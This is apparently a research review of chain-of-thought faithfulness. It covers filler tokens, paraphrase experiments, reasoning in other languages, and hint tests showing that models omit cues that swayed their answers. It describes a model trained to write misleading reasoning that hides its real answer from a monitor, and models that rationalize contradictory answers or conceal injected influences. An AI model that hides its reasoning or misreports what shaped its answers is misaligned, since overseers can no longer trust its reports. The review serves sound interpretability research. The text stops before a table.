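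The chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA and fewer than 10% on the school science questions. So the view that the chain of thought only reports the reasoning fitted this model well on the science questions but badly on AQuA.

On LogiQA, the reasoning text changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have turned nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Accuracy can therefore stay level even when the text strongly influences individual answers. In the dispute over banned words, this means an unchanged score wouldn't show that a vocabulary ban had no effect.

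When Lanham and colleagues paraphrased a model's reasoning, its accuracy closely matched its accuracy with the original text on almost every task. They concluded that the specific phrasing was unlikely to carry the information that makes reasoning improve accuracy. This is good evidence against the strong identity view, but here too, comparing total scores would miss cases where rewording made some answers right and a similar number wrong.

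Dots in place of reasoning did not raise accuracy at any length, and a long row of them lowered it slightly on two of the eight sets of questions. On seven of the sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models relied less on their reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier, probably because a stronger model can answer more questions without any working.

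Today's models are much stronger, and in these tests, they often show little reliance on their written reasoning for questions they can answer from memory. In 2026, Resck and colleagues tested four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with harsher edits, keeping only the first third of the text or swapping one word for its antonym. In English, the antonym swap shifted the probability of only about 4% of answers to knowledge questions, though this share varied widely between languages.

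### Learning from reworded reasoning

A model might use its phrasing as a code, for instance by choosing a numbered list over a bulleted one to store information for later. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reports a test for such a code. Researchers had an older Claude model paraphrase 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. They then trained one copy of the base model, the version from before it learned to reason at length, on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the originals had contained an important code, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse. The two models scored almost the same on the MATH competition problems.

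The paraphrases didn't always preserve the meaning. In one example, the original solution correctly finds that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and continues, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase replaces the hesitation with "This is wrong" before the same check. The model trained on these paraphrases still did well, which suggests that rechecking can be useful even when the sentence introducing it is false. A different set of paraphrases, made in chunks and less consistent in style, gave worse results, especially in smaller models.

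This experiment favours the carrier view more strongly than the 2023 paraphrase test does, since the solutions are longer and come from a more capable model. But it shows only that a model can learn to solve problems from reworded steps, not that it can switch to new wording halfway through a problem without doing worse. When the researchers tried paraphrasing each paragraph during generation, the model seemed distracted. Asking it to split its thoughts into blocks reduced accuracy by 7% even without rewording. The paraphraser could also keep "to be" and "to have", so the experiment doesn't show whether those verbs in particular matter.

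### Dots that help

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) confirmed that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common tests, but many later models do gain. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately and compared their answers with and without a preceding count from 1 to about 100. Each prompt included ten solved examples in the same format. The table shows six models' accuracy on nested arithmetic and on products of two four-digit numbers.

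| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, after counting | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, after counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

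Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, the most of any model. Baherwani and colleagues flag this result because the model's interface didn't let them write the count for it, and the usable replies may not be representative.

Counting can help because a model processes every token through all its layers, and later positions can use what earlier ones computed. A hundred extra tokens give the model a hundred extra positions where it can work on the question in parallel. They don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, because the model can't record intermediate results in a fixed count.

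*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains in two open models on questions with a clear intermediate step. On questions that add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3 answered 54% correctly without filler and about 72% after 100 or more filler tokens. On small systems of equations, filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When a question required adding two facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less.

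To check whether the models used what they computed at the dots, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. They copied the model's stored internal results at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about the 96th most probable to about the 11th, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. The dots are identical in both questions, so the information must be in the internal results, not the text.

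However, some of the gain does not come from working on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, and the gain on multiplication without solved examples remained. They suggest that the filler may change where the model attends. They also tried 17 kinds of filler on this model, including digits of pi and lists of animals. The kinds that hurt most without solved examples became the most helpful when solved examples were added.

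These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's words are its thinking, since a row of dots contains no words. They also complicate the carrier view, because a text can help without carrying any steps. They suggest another reason to be careful with small gains from unusual instructions. If mentioning irrelevant animals can raise or lower accuracy by several points depending on the rest of the prompt, a list of banned words might too, for reasons unrelated to the ban. But extra room for hidden computation is a poor explanation of Jehu-Appiah's results, because the bans made the answers shorter, and Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question didn't help.

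Filler such as dots is also no substitute for written steps on longer problems. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering MATH problems, and it did poorly, as did a model trained to answer without any working. Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning.

### Repeating the question

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven models the prompt twice and asked for an answer without reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly. Their threshold for significance was loose, but chance would have produced only a few significant gains and about as many significant losses.

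The biggest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. In one, the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. A language model reads from left to right, so it first goes through the list before reaching the question. With a second reading, when the question is already in its context, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21% to 97%.

Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not improve performance, although one of the seven models was DeepSeek V3, which Brauer and colleagues later found to benefit from dots. The two teams used different questions. Brauer and colleagues also included solved examples that contained filler, whereas the padded prompts included an instruction to ignore the periods.

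*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three sets of reading and general-knowledge questions. The experiment repeated only the question, so the model saw the material before it only once.

Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt made little difference when they asked models for step-by-step reasoning, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that models often start their reasoning by restating the question anyway. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from rereading the question, which a model could do with almost any wording.

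### Reasoning text with a wrong or empty meaning

Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B to write misleading reasoning. They rewarded it for answering correctly and penalized it when a base model could get the right answer from the same reasoning. The trained model learned to state the correct answer early, write a cue word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong conclusion. The base model followed the argument to the wrong conclusion, while the trained model returned to the answer it had stated before the cue word.

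The model relied on this text, even though a person reading it would misunderstand how the model chose its answer. The wording probably mattered as well, because the cue word marked where the real answer was. Levy and colleagues imagined a similar case, a program that stores every number with 10 added. But the reward here encouraged the trick, so this result is weak evidence about models with ordinary training.

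In a related experiment, the model received two school mathematics questions at once and wrote reasoning for each. The reward depended on the second answer, and another model penalized any reasoning about the second question that appeared under the first. The trained model got 96.5% of the second questions right. Its score stayed the same when a single random token replaced the reasoning for the first question, but fell to 94.4% when that reasoning was deleted and nothing put in its place. The drop therefore came from leaving the position empty, not from losing useful reasoning hidden there.

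Deletion caused a small loss, but the control with a random token is still useful because removing a passage, whether by deletion or by a ban, also changes the usual layout of the text. Without a meaningless replacement for comparison, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the changed layout for evidence that the model used the content.

### Symbolic shorthand

Some researchers give models a shorter notation to reason in. The ORION project trained models to reason in a symbolic language called Mentalese, and reported that they used 4 to 16 times fewer tokens while keeping 90 to 98% of their accuracy. A model that normally gets 80% of questions right would then score between 72 and 78%. Sketch-of-Thought instead uses prompts that ask models to abbreviate their working.

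Similar accuracy doesn't show that the model took the same steps. It may have answered different questions correctly. If a model scores 80% in prose and 78% in shorthand, it may have answered as few as 58% of the questions correctly in both. Even when both answers to a question are right, the steps may differ. "12/3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8" records the same steps as the prose solution to the pen question, but "12 × 2/3 = 8" uses the price of a single pen instead of counting groups of three.

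A shorter text may also leave out steps that the model still performs internally. In Baherwani and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the four-digit multiplications right without working or filler, though the warning about selection applies to this model too. It could leave the working for such a product out of its notes and lose almost no accuracy. Or the shorthand may save tokens by dropping repeated checks, which Luo and Chen found can take up a large share of a reasoning model's output. The model would then do less work, but the steps that produced the answer could be the same.

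Which words the notation leaves out seems to matter more than how many. Anthropic's researchers deleted words at random from reasoning text and trained a model on the result. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. A notation that uses a quarter of the usual tokens omits far more, but it can keep the numbers and operations. The comparison is rough, because garbled prose may also be hard for a model to learn.

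Perturbation tests could help settle whether the steps are the same. An experimenter could change "12/3 = 4" to "12/3 = 6" in the shorthand, make the same change in the prose, and see whether both answers change to 12 dollars. If only the prose answer changes, the model isn't using that step of the shorthand. The training that taught ORION the notation also changed the model, so comparing it with the original doesn't isolate the effect of the notation. Prompting for shorthand avoids this problem, although the prompt may have its own effects.

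### Text the model would not have written

The main objection to all these tests is that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction may reveal little about how it normally reasons. In an extreme case, Baherwani and colleagues put lists of animals, fruits or colours before the answer, and Qwen3.5-397B's score on multiplication fell from about 90% to nearly zero. The model had abandoned the short answer format and written long replies. A researcher who counted changed answers could mistake this drop for strong reliance on the missing reasoning.

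A test can also miss a model's reliance on its reasoning text if the replacement text is unnatural. Macar and colleagues got only weak effects from sentences that the model hadn't written itself, so a paraphrase that changes nothing doesn't settle whether the model relies on its original wording.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open reasoning models could tell when their reasoning had been altered. They altered half of the chains of thought, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked whether it had, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most results were only modestly better than that, and many were not reliably better. On two of the three sets of questions, the models mostly failed to notice that the second half of their reasoning was missing. They did little better when the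 whole text came from another model. Without a warning, they performed at chance.

Napa and colleagues then told the models what kind of edit had been made to a single step and asked them to locate it. The models located a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time, and an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own, so they seem to have noticed oddities in the text rather than departures from their own style. Amii's statement that a restarted model can't distinguish its own reasoning from a modified version is therefore slightly too strong, but close to right for these models.

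This eases the worry that a model might recognize the experiment and change its behaviour on purpose. It doesn't answer the main objection, because a model may react to unfamiliar phrasing without being able to report it, just as Claude's accuracy fell when it had to write in blocks. The models in this study may also have noticed more than they reported, at least when they had to report within the chain of thought, where they follow instructions poorly.

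Macar and colleagues respond to the objection by resampling. They return to a point in the reasoning, let the model write many continuations, and compare those that contain the content of interest with those that don't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model starts the pen problem 100 times. In 60 runs it groups the pens, and 54 of those runs reach the right answer (90%). In the other 40 it works out the price of one pen, and 28 reach the right answer (70%). The model wrote every sentence itself, and only chance determined which approach each run took. The two groups of runs may still differ in other ways, for example if the unit-price solutions also involve more rounding.

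Resampling also helps when an experimenter deletes a sentence. The model may write the same thing again a few lines later, which can make the deleted sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is, meaning how persistently its content returns after removal.

The same method could test a vocabulary ban without instructing the model or inserting text it didn't write. An experimenter could have the model write one sentence at a time and redraw any sentence that contains a form of "to be" until one doesn't. Unlike blocking single tokens, this would let the model start the sentence differently. It would still select for different steps as well as different words, so an experimenter who found a gain would also need to test redrawing sentences for a trivial reason, such as containing "very". The amount of sampling would be manageable.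 If 30% of a model's sentences avoid the verb, each sentence would take three or four draws on average, whereas getting ten such sentences in a row without redrawing would take about 170,000 attempts.

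## Reasoning in another human language

A model that reasons in Swahili instead of English uses a different grammar and changes nearly every word, which is a much larger change than banning "to be". If words and grammar shape a model's inferences, as the identity view holds, the effect should be easiest to see here. Changing the language does have large effects, but models have learned from far more text in some languages than in others, and this difference explains more of the evidence than grammar does.

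### Getting a model to think in French

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six open reasoning models 370 questions in each of 11 languages. The questions came from AIME, GPQA and the school maths set MGSM. In some runs, they only told the model which language to think in. In others, they also wrote the first sentence of its chain of thought in that language, such as the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French". The table shows the averages for two models with 32 billion parameters.

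| Model and test | Requested language, instruction | Requested language, opening supplied | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek distilled, GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
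| Skywork-OR1, GPQA | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1, MGSM | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

On AIME, the DeepSeek model nearly always reasoned in English when told to use French, and usually in Chinese when told to use Japanese. The supplied opening got about half the runs to switch to the requested language, but lowered overall accuracy by 8.5 points. If the other runs lost nothing, those that switched lost about 16 points on average (8.5 / 0.516). The opening sentence itself probably didn't cause the drop, since reasoning in English still scored highest when the model got an English opening, and the opening didn't lower accuracy on MGSM, where the model mostly followed the language instruction anyway.

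A model's score can also be inflated when it doesn't reason in the language it was told to use. *ExpLang* (2026) points out that a model that slips into English gets credit for reasoning in another language, and corrects for this by excluding such answers or marking them wrong. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly measures accuracy, the language of the thinking and the language of the answer separately.

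Most of the newer models in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) still reasoned mainly in English, whatever the language of the question. A model's score on questions in another language is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons in that language. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), for example, a Claude model scored 5.1 points lower in Thai than in English at 2.22 times the cost, but the gap could come from difficulty reading the question or from flaws in the test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traces many errors on MGSM to faulty translations, one of which turned "Tuesday" into "Thursday", and to programs that misread the answers.

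Training can make a model reason in another language, provided it knows the language well enough. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, rewarded the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B for thinking in Japanese. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 chains of thought contained any Japanese. A version of the model with extra training on Japanese text learned to think in Japanese every time within a few hundred steps. It stayed competitive on most English tests but fell behind on several Japanese ones. It also scored slightly lower on everyday moral questions from Japan than the English-reasoning model it was trained from, 86.7% against 88.3%. So reasoning in Japanese didn't help even with Japanese culture, although Jinnai suspects that training mostly on maths and code had weakened the model's social judgement.

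The amount of training in a language seems to matter more than the size of the model. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters did better in English than one with 32 billion did in another language. For languages with little or moderate training text, 1,000 worked solutions in the language were as useful as 20,000 in English. But to reason in English, the model first has to translate the question, and *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) attributes a substantial share of the errors in English reasoning to mistakes in that translation.

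### The same steps, or different ones?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model reasons differently in Chinese or only less well. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared the written reasoning of six recent models in seven languages, using only pairs of texts that both reached the right answer. They paired each step with its closest counterpart in the other text and scored the similarity from 0 (unrelated sentences) to about 1 (direct translations). The averages fell between 0.50 and 0.63. By this measure, changing the language altered the written steps more than rewording the question in English did.

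The match was weakest at the step that states the answer, even though both texts gave the same answer, so the measure must partly reflect how the model expressed itself. Still, in two language pairs, the measure agreed with bilingual readers better than a comparison of whole texts did. Sun and colleagues make no claim about the hidden computation.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter model had written for an MGSM problem in one language, put it under the same problem in another language, and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy on the Chinese questions dropped to 40% with Telugu reasoning, while accuracy on the Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese reasoning. Much of the difference in accuracy between languages therefore comes through the reasoning text.

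They also translated the Swahili and Telugu reasoning into English before inserting it, and accuracy usually rose. This is close to the arm of the ideal experiment that keeps the steps and changes the words, so the rise counts against a pure carrier view, on which any readable phrasing will do. It doesn't require English to have any special logical power, since the model was trained on far more English, and machine translation may also have fixed some garbled sentences.

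The reasoning language can affect moral verdicts too. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models personal dilemmas in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, testing all four combinations. Changing the reasoning language shifted the models' verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted them by 3.5. In one dilemma, rich parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend without a paternity test, and a model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

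Chinese and English writers may well express different opinions about family duty, and a model could learn these opinions without any influence from grammar. So this result is not clear evidence of linguistic relativity in a model. The instruction for Chinese also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which encourages it to play a role. Li and colleagues included a control for style because of this risk, and they don't claim to observe the model's internal computation.

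### The Reliance Hypothesis

A model may also depend on its written reasoning more in one language than in another, as in the Yoruba example from Resck and colleagues. Their Reliance Hypothesis is that a model relies on this reasoning when it can't recall the answer, which is more common in languages with little training data. Calculation problems are different because the model needs its working in every language. Reliance should therefore be higher the less training data a language has, but only on questions of knowledge.

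They tested this in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, with four small open models (Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Aya). Professional translators had produced parallel versions of the 1,347 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 771 tested knowledge (medicine, world religions and global facts) and 576 tested reasoning (mathematics and formal logic). They measured each language's resources by counting its tokens in a large public collection of web text, which has about 2.8 trillion in English and 43,000 in Yoruba.

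They applied the four perturbation tests and fitted this regression separately for knowledge and reasoning questions:

reliance(m, s, ℓ) = α(m) + γ(s) + β × R(ℓ) + error

Here reliance(m, s, ℓ) is the average drop in the log-probability of the original answer for model m on subject s in language ℓ. The terms α(m) and γ(s) account for differences in overall reliance between models and between subjects. R(ℓ) is the base-10 logarithm of the language's token count, so the slope β is the change in reliance when a language has ten times as much text. A negative slope means models rely more on their reasoning in languages with less text.

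| Edit to the reasoning | Slope, knowledge | Slope, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | +0.24* |
| Replace it with dots | −0.15* | +0.08 |
| Change one word to its opposite | −0.16* | +0.01 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters | −0.22* | −0.03 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant slopes. Thousands of answers can't make up for having only eight languages, so Resck and colleagues tested each slope by reassigning the token counts to the languages in all 40,320 possible orders and checking how often a slope as extreme came up.

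For the one-word mistake, English and Yoruba differ by 7.8 units of R, so the slope predicts a difference of about 1.25 in log-probability. The actual difference was 1.2, which means the mistake cut the original answer's probability by a factor about three times larger in Yoruba than in English.

On knowledge questions, three of the four edits support the hypothesis. The fourth, keeping only the first third of the reasoning, produced no significant trend. On reasoning questions, reliance measured with this edit was higher in languages with *more* text. Perhaps the later steps in Yoruba were often so poor that losing them didn't matter.

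The rise came from how often the text affected the answer. On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake lowered the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba by more than about 1%, but the drops weren't significantly larger in Yoruba. Such a drop usually leaves the answer unchanged. On the questions about world religions, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

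When the same questions were asked in both languages, the mistake changed 80 knowledge answers only in Yoruba and 9 only in English. It changed 73 reasoning answers only in Yoruba and 40 only in English. In languages with less text, a mistake moved more of the reasoning answers but moved each one less, so the average stayed flat.

### Confidence, and a Simpson's paradox

If missing knowledge is the cause, a model should be less confident in a low-resource language such as Yoruba, and controlling for confidence should shrink the slope. Adding the probability of the final answer to the regression removed 87% of the slope for the one-word mistake on knowledge questions, but three other measures of confidence, such as the answer's margin over the next option, made the slope slightly steeper. Resck and colleagues admit that these percentages are imprecise, because there were only eight languages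 and confidence was closely tied to resources. Confidence also can't explain why the results differ between knowledge and reasoning questions, because it rose with a language's resources at almost the same rate for both.

For the one-word mistake on knowledge questions, the models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Average confidence and average reliance had a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages. Within a single language, the correlation averaged −0.01, so low confidence in a particular answer doesn't indicate that the model relied on its reasoning. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses within them.

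Resck and colleagues say this is expected if the cause belongs to the language as a whole. But their hypothesis concerns whether a model can recall a particular fact, and even in Yoruba it will recall some facts and not others. Its answers should depend more on the written reasoning when it can't recall the fact. This pattern may not have appeared because Resck and colleagues measured confidence after the models had read their own reasoning, and a model can be very confident in an answer it got entirely from that reasoning. A better test would first ask each question without any reasoning, then check whether reliance on the reasoning is higher for the questions the model got wrong.

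### How far to trust the result

The models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba. Aya's rate in Yoruba was 4% and Llama's was 13%, so the Yoruba results come mostly from Gemma and Qwen. Without Aya and Llama, the knowledge slope for the one-word mistake shrinks from −0.16 to −0.06. It is still significant, but it no longer differs significantly from the reasoning slope. Using only correct answers halves the knowledge slope, which is then no longer significant.

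The edits were also not always clean. The paraphrases often altered the meaning, which made them closer to corruption than to rewording, and only about half of the "one-word" mistakes in Swahili and Bengali changed just one word. The slope was still significant, at −0.10, when the test included only clean edits. Dots avoid this problem and gave the most robust difference between knowledge and reasoning questions. Larger models, which know more in every language, may behave differently.

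Greater reliance on written reasoning doesn't mean better reasoning, either, because a model can follow its working closely and still get the wrong answer. Accuracy among the usable answers was 67% in English and 31% in Yoruba, where guessing would give 25%.

Even with these weaknesses, the result shows how changing the language could make the written reasoning matter more, even if the new language's grammar plays no special role. Yoruba grammar is the same in questions about medicine and algebra, so an explanation based on grammar would have to account for why the effect appears mainly in medicine. Gaps in the model's knowledge explain this easily. A stricter test would compare languages with similar amounts of text and very different grammars, such as Spanish and Chinese.

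The same could apply to word bans. English without "to be" is rare, so a model has had little training on it and might recall facts less easily in that style. It would then depend more on its written steps, regardless of what the verb contributes to logic. Jehu-Appiah measured accuracy, not how much a model relied on those steps, so the two experiments can't show whether this happened.

### Mathematics in eleven languages

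Zhao and colleagues also ran perturbation tests on MGSM and concluded that models rely more on their reasoning in languages other than English. This seems to conflict with the flat trend that Resck and colleagues found on reasoning questions, which were mostly mathematical.

The conclusion depends heavily on one test, which changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model repeated the wrong number in 12% of its English answers, compared with 40 to 61% in the other ten languages. But removing the last third of the reasoning instead lowered its accuracy by 26 points in English, well within the range for the other languages. So the model did use its English text, and was probably better at detecting in English that the last number didn't follow from the earlier steps.

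The pattern also varies between models. The distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters copied the wrong number about as often in English as in many other languages, and the Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language. Low scores also complicate the comparison, because Zhao and colleagues measured lost accuracy, and a model that gets almost nothing right in Telugu has little accuracy to lose. Resck and colleagues measured the drop in the probability of a model's own answer, which avoids that problem.

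### Does Chinese teach a model a different logic of cause?

*Under the Shadow of Babel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct claim about the role of grammar. It introduces BICAUSE, a set of 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions. In one chain, a toaster heats up and toasts the bread, which spreads an aroma. The model reads the chain and completes a sentence about the final result. A reversed version starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster.

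They argue that Chinese writers usually put the cause first, and that models absorb this habit and apply it rigidly. Their main evidence comes from a small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B. In Chinese, it paid most attention to the cause when the cause came first, and too much to the final effect when the order was reversed. Its accuracy on the reversed Chinese chains also fell by 14 points. Their appendix gives the scores for larger models:

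| Model | English, cause first | English, reversed | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

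Mistral shows a smaller drop in Chinese, but all four larger Qwen models did slightly better on the reversed Chinese chains. Two small Llama models scored too erratically to support either view. If these models followed a different logic of cause and effect in Chinese, it's hard to see why the drop would disappear in a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that reversed chains are grammatical in Chinese but rare, and so probably scarce in the training data. The small model therefore seems to struggle because it was trained on too few examples of this sentence pattern. The task also involves completing a sentence whose answer is already in the text, so it tests reading Chinese more than reasoning in it.

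## Influences that the stated reasoning leaves out

Editing a model's reasoning text shows whether the answer depends on what the text contains, but not whether something missing from the text also affected the answer. Researchers look for such omissions with hint tests, in which they plant a cue in the question, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Models often leave the cue out. Researchers disagree about what that proves, which matters for word bans because a ban can force a model to leave something out.

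### One question in a hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran hint tests on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. For the earlier question about the price of twelve pens (three cost 2 dollars), the procedure would go like this:

1. Ask the question without a hint. Suppose the model answers 8 dollars.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random, say 12 dollars, and ask again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours 12 dollars.
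3. Compare the answers. If the model has switched from 8 to 12, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it still answers 8, or has moved to 9, the question drops out.
4. Read the reasoning from the second run. "The professor picked 12, and an expert is probably right" discloses the hint. "Twelve pens make six groups of three, at 2 dollars a group" doesn't.

The result is the share of influenced answers that come with a disclosure:

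Disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Many papers call this figure a faithfulness rate, but it measures only whether the reasoning acknowledges one known influence.

### Disclosure rates

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As one cue, they arranged the answer options in the solved examples so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when the answer there was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models' explanations never mentioned the order.

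In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed one, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

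Young used the same six kinds of hint, with more explicit wording, on 498 questions. The table covers five of the six kinds and combines results from the 12 models. The sixth kind, which moved the chosen wrong option to the top of the list, switched only 186 answers.

| Hint | Answers switched | Disclosed, Claude as judge | Disclosed, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
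| A professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two scoring methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint. The keyword method accepted any text with a matching phrase and sent only the rest to a panel of models. The other method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often judged that their reasoning didn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

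By Claude's judgement, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted the rate poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Barez and colleagues cite a third study, in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. Young cites a fourth, on logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The disclosure rate evidently depends on the hint and the scoring as well as the model.

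Some switches may also be accidental. The hint about an earlier answer switched 650 of 5,976 answers. If any irrelevant sentence would have moved 2% of the answers to the chosen option, about 120 of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the reasoning had no influence to disclose in those cases. For the stolen key, 120 switches would be under 4% of the total. Accidental switches could therefore explain part of the gap between the two hints, and a control with an irrelevant sentence would measure how common they are.

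### Contradictions without a planted hint

Stated reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the printed example, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

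Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but no single rule supports both answers. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions of the question differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that kind of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5% of pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was next at 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet producing only two unfaithful pairs with a short thinking budget.

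Both of Jehu-Appiah's experiments also used GPT-4o-mini. If it can produce plausible arguments for contradictory answers, its reasoning under a ban is a poor guide to why an answer changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues also consider that the order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and that the model might then actually reason from those facts. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside a model before it began to reason. But where the difference in recall is the right explanation, a small change of wording has changed the inference itself, which is what a defender of word bans needs to show.

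### Injected thoughts

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the influence in the model's reasoning instead of the question. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models nearly always included Einstein in that list. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that told it to leave him out. A plausible version said that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and an extreme version expressed hatred of humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

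The table gives averages over 50 such questions, with 100 runs per question for each model and version.

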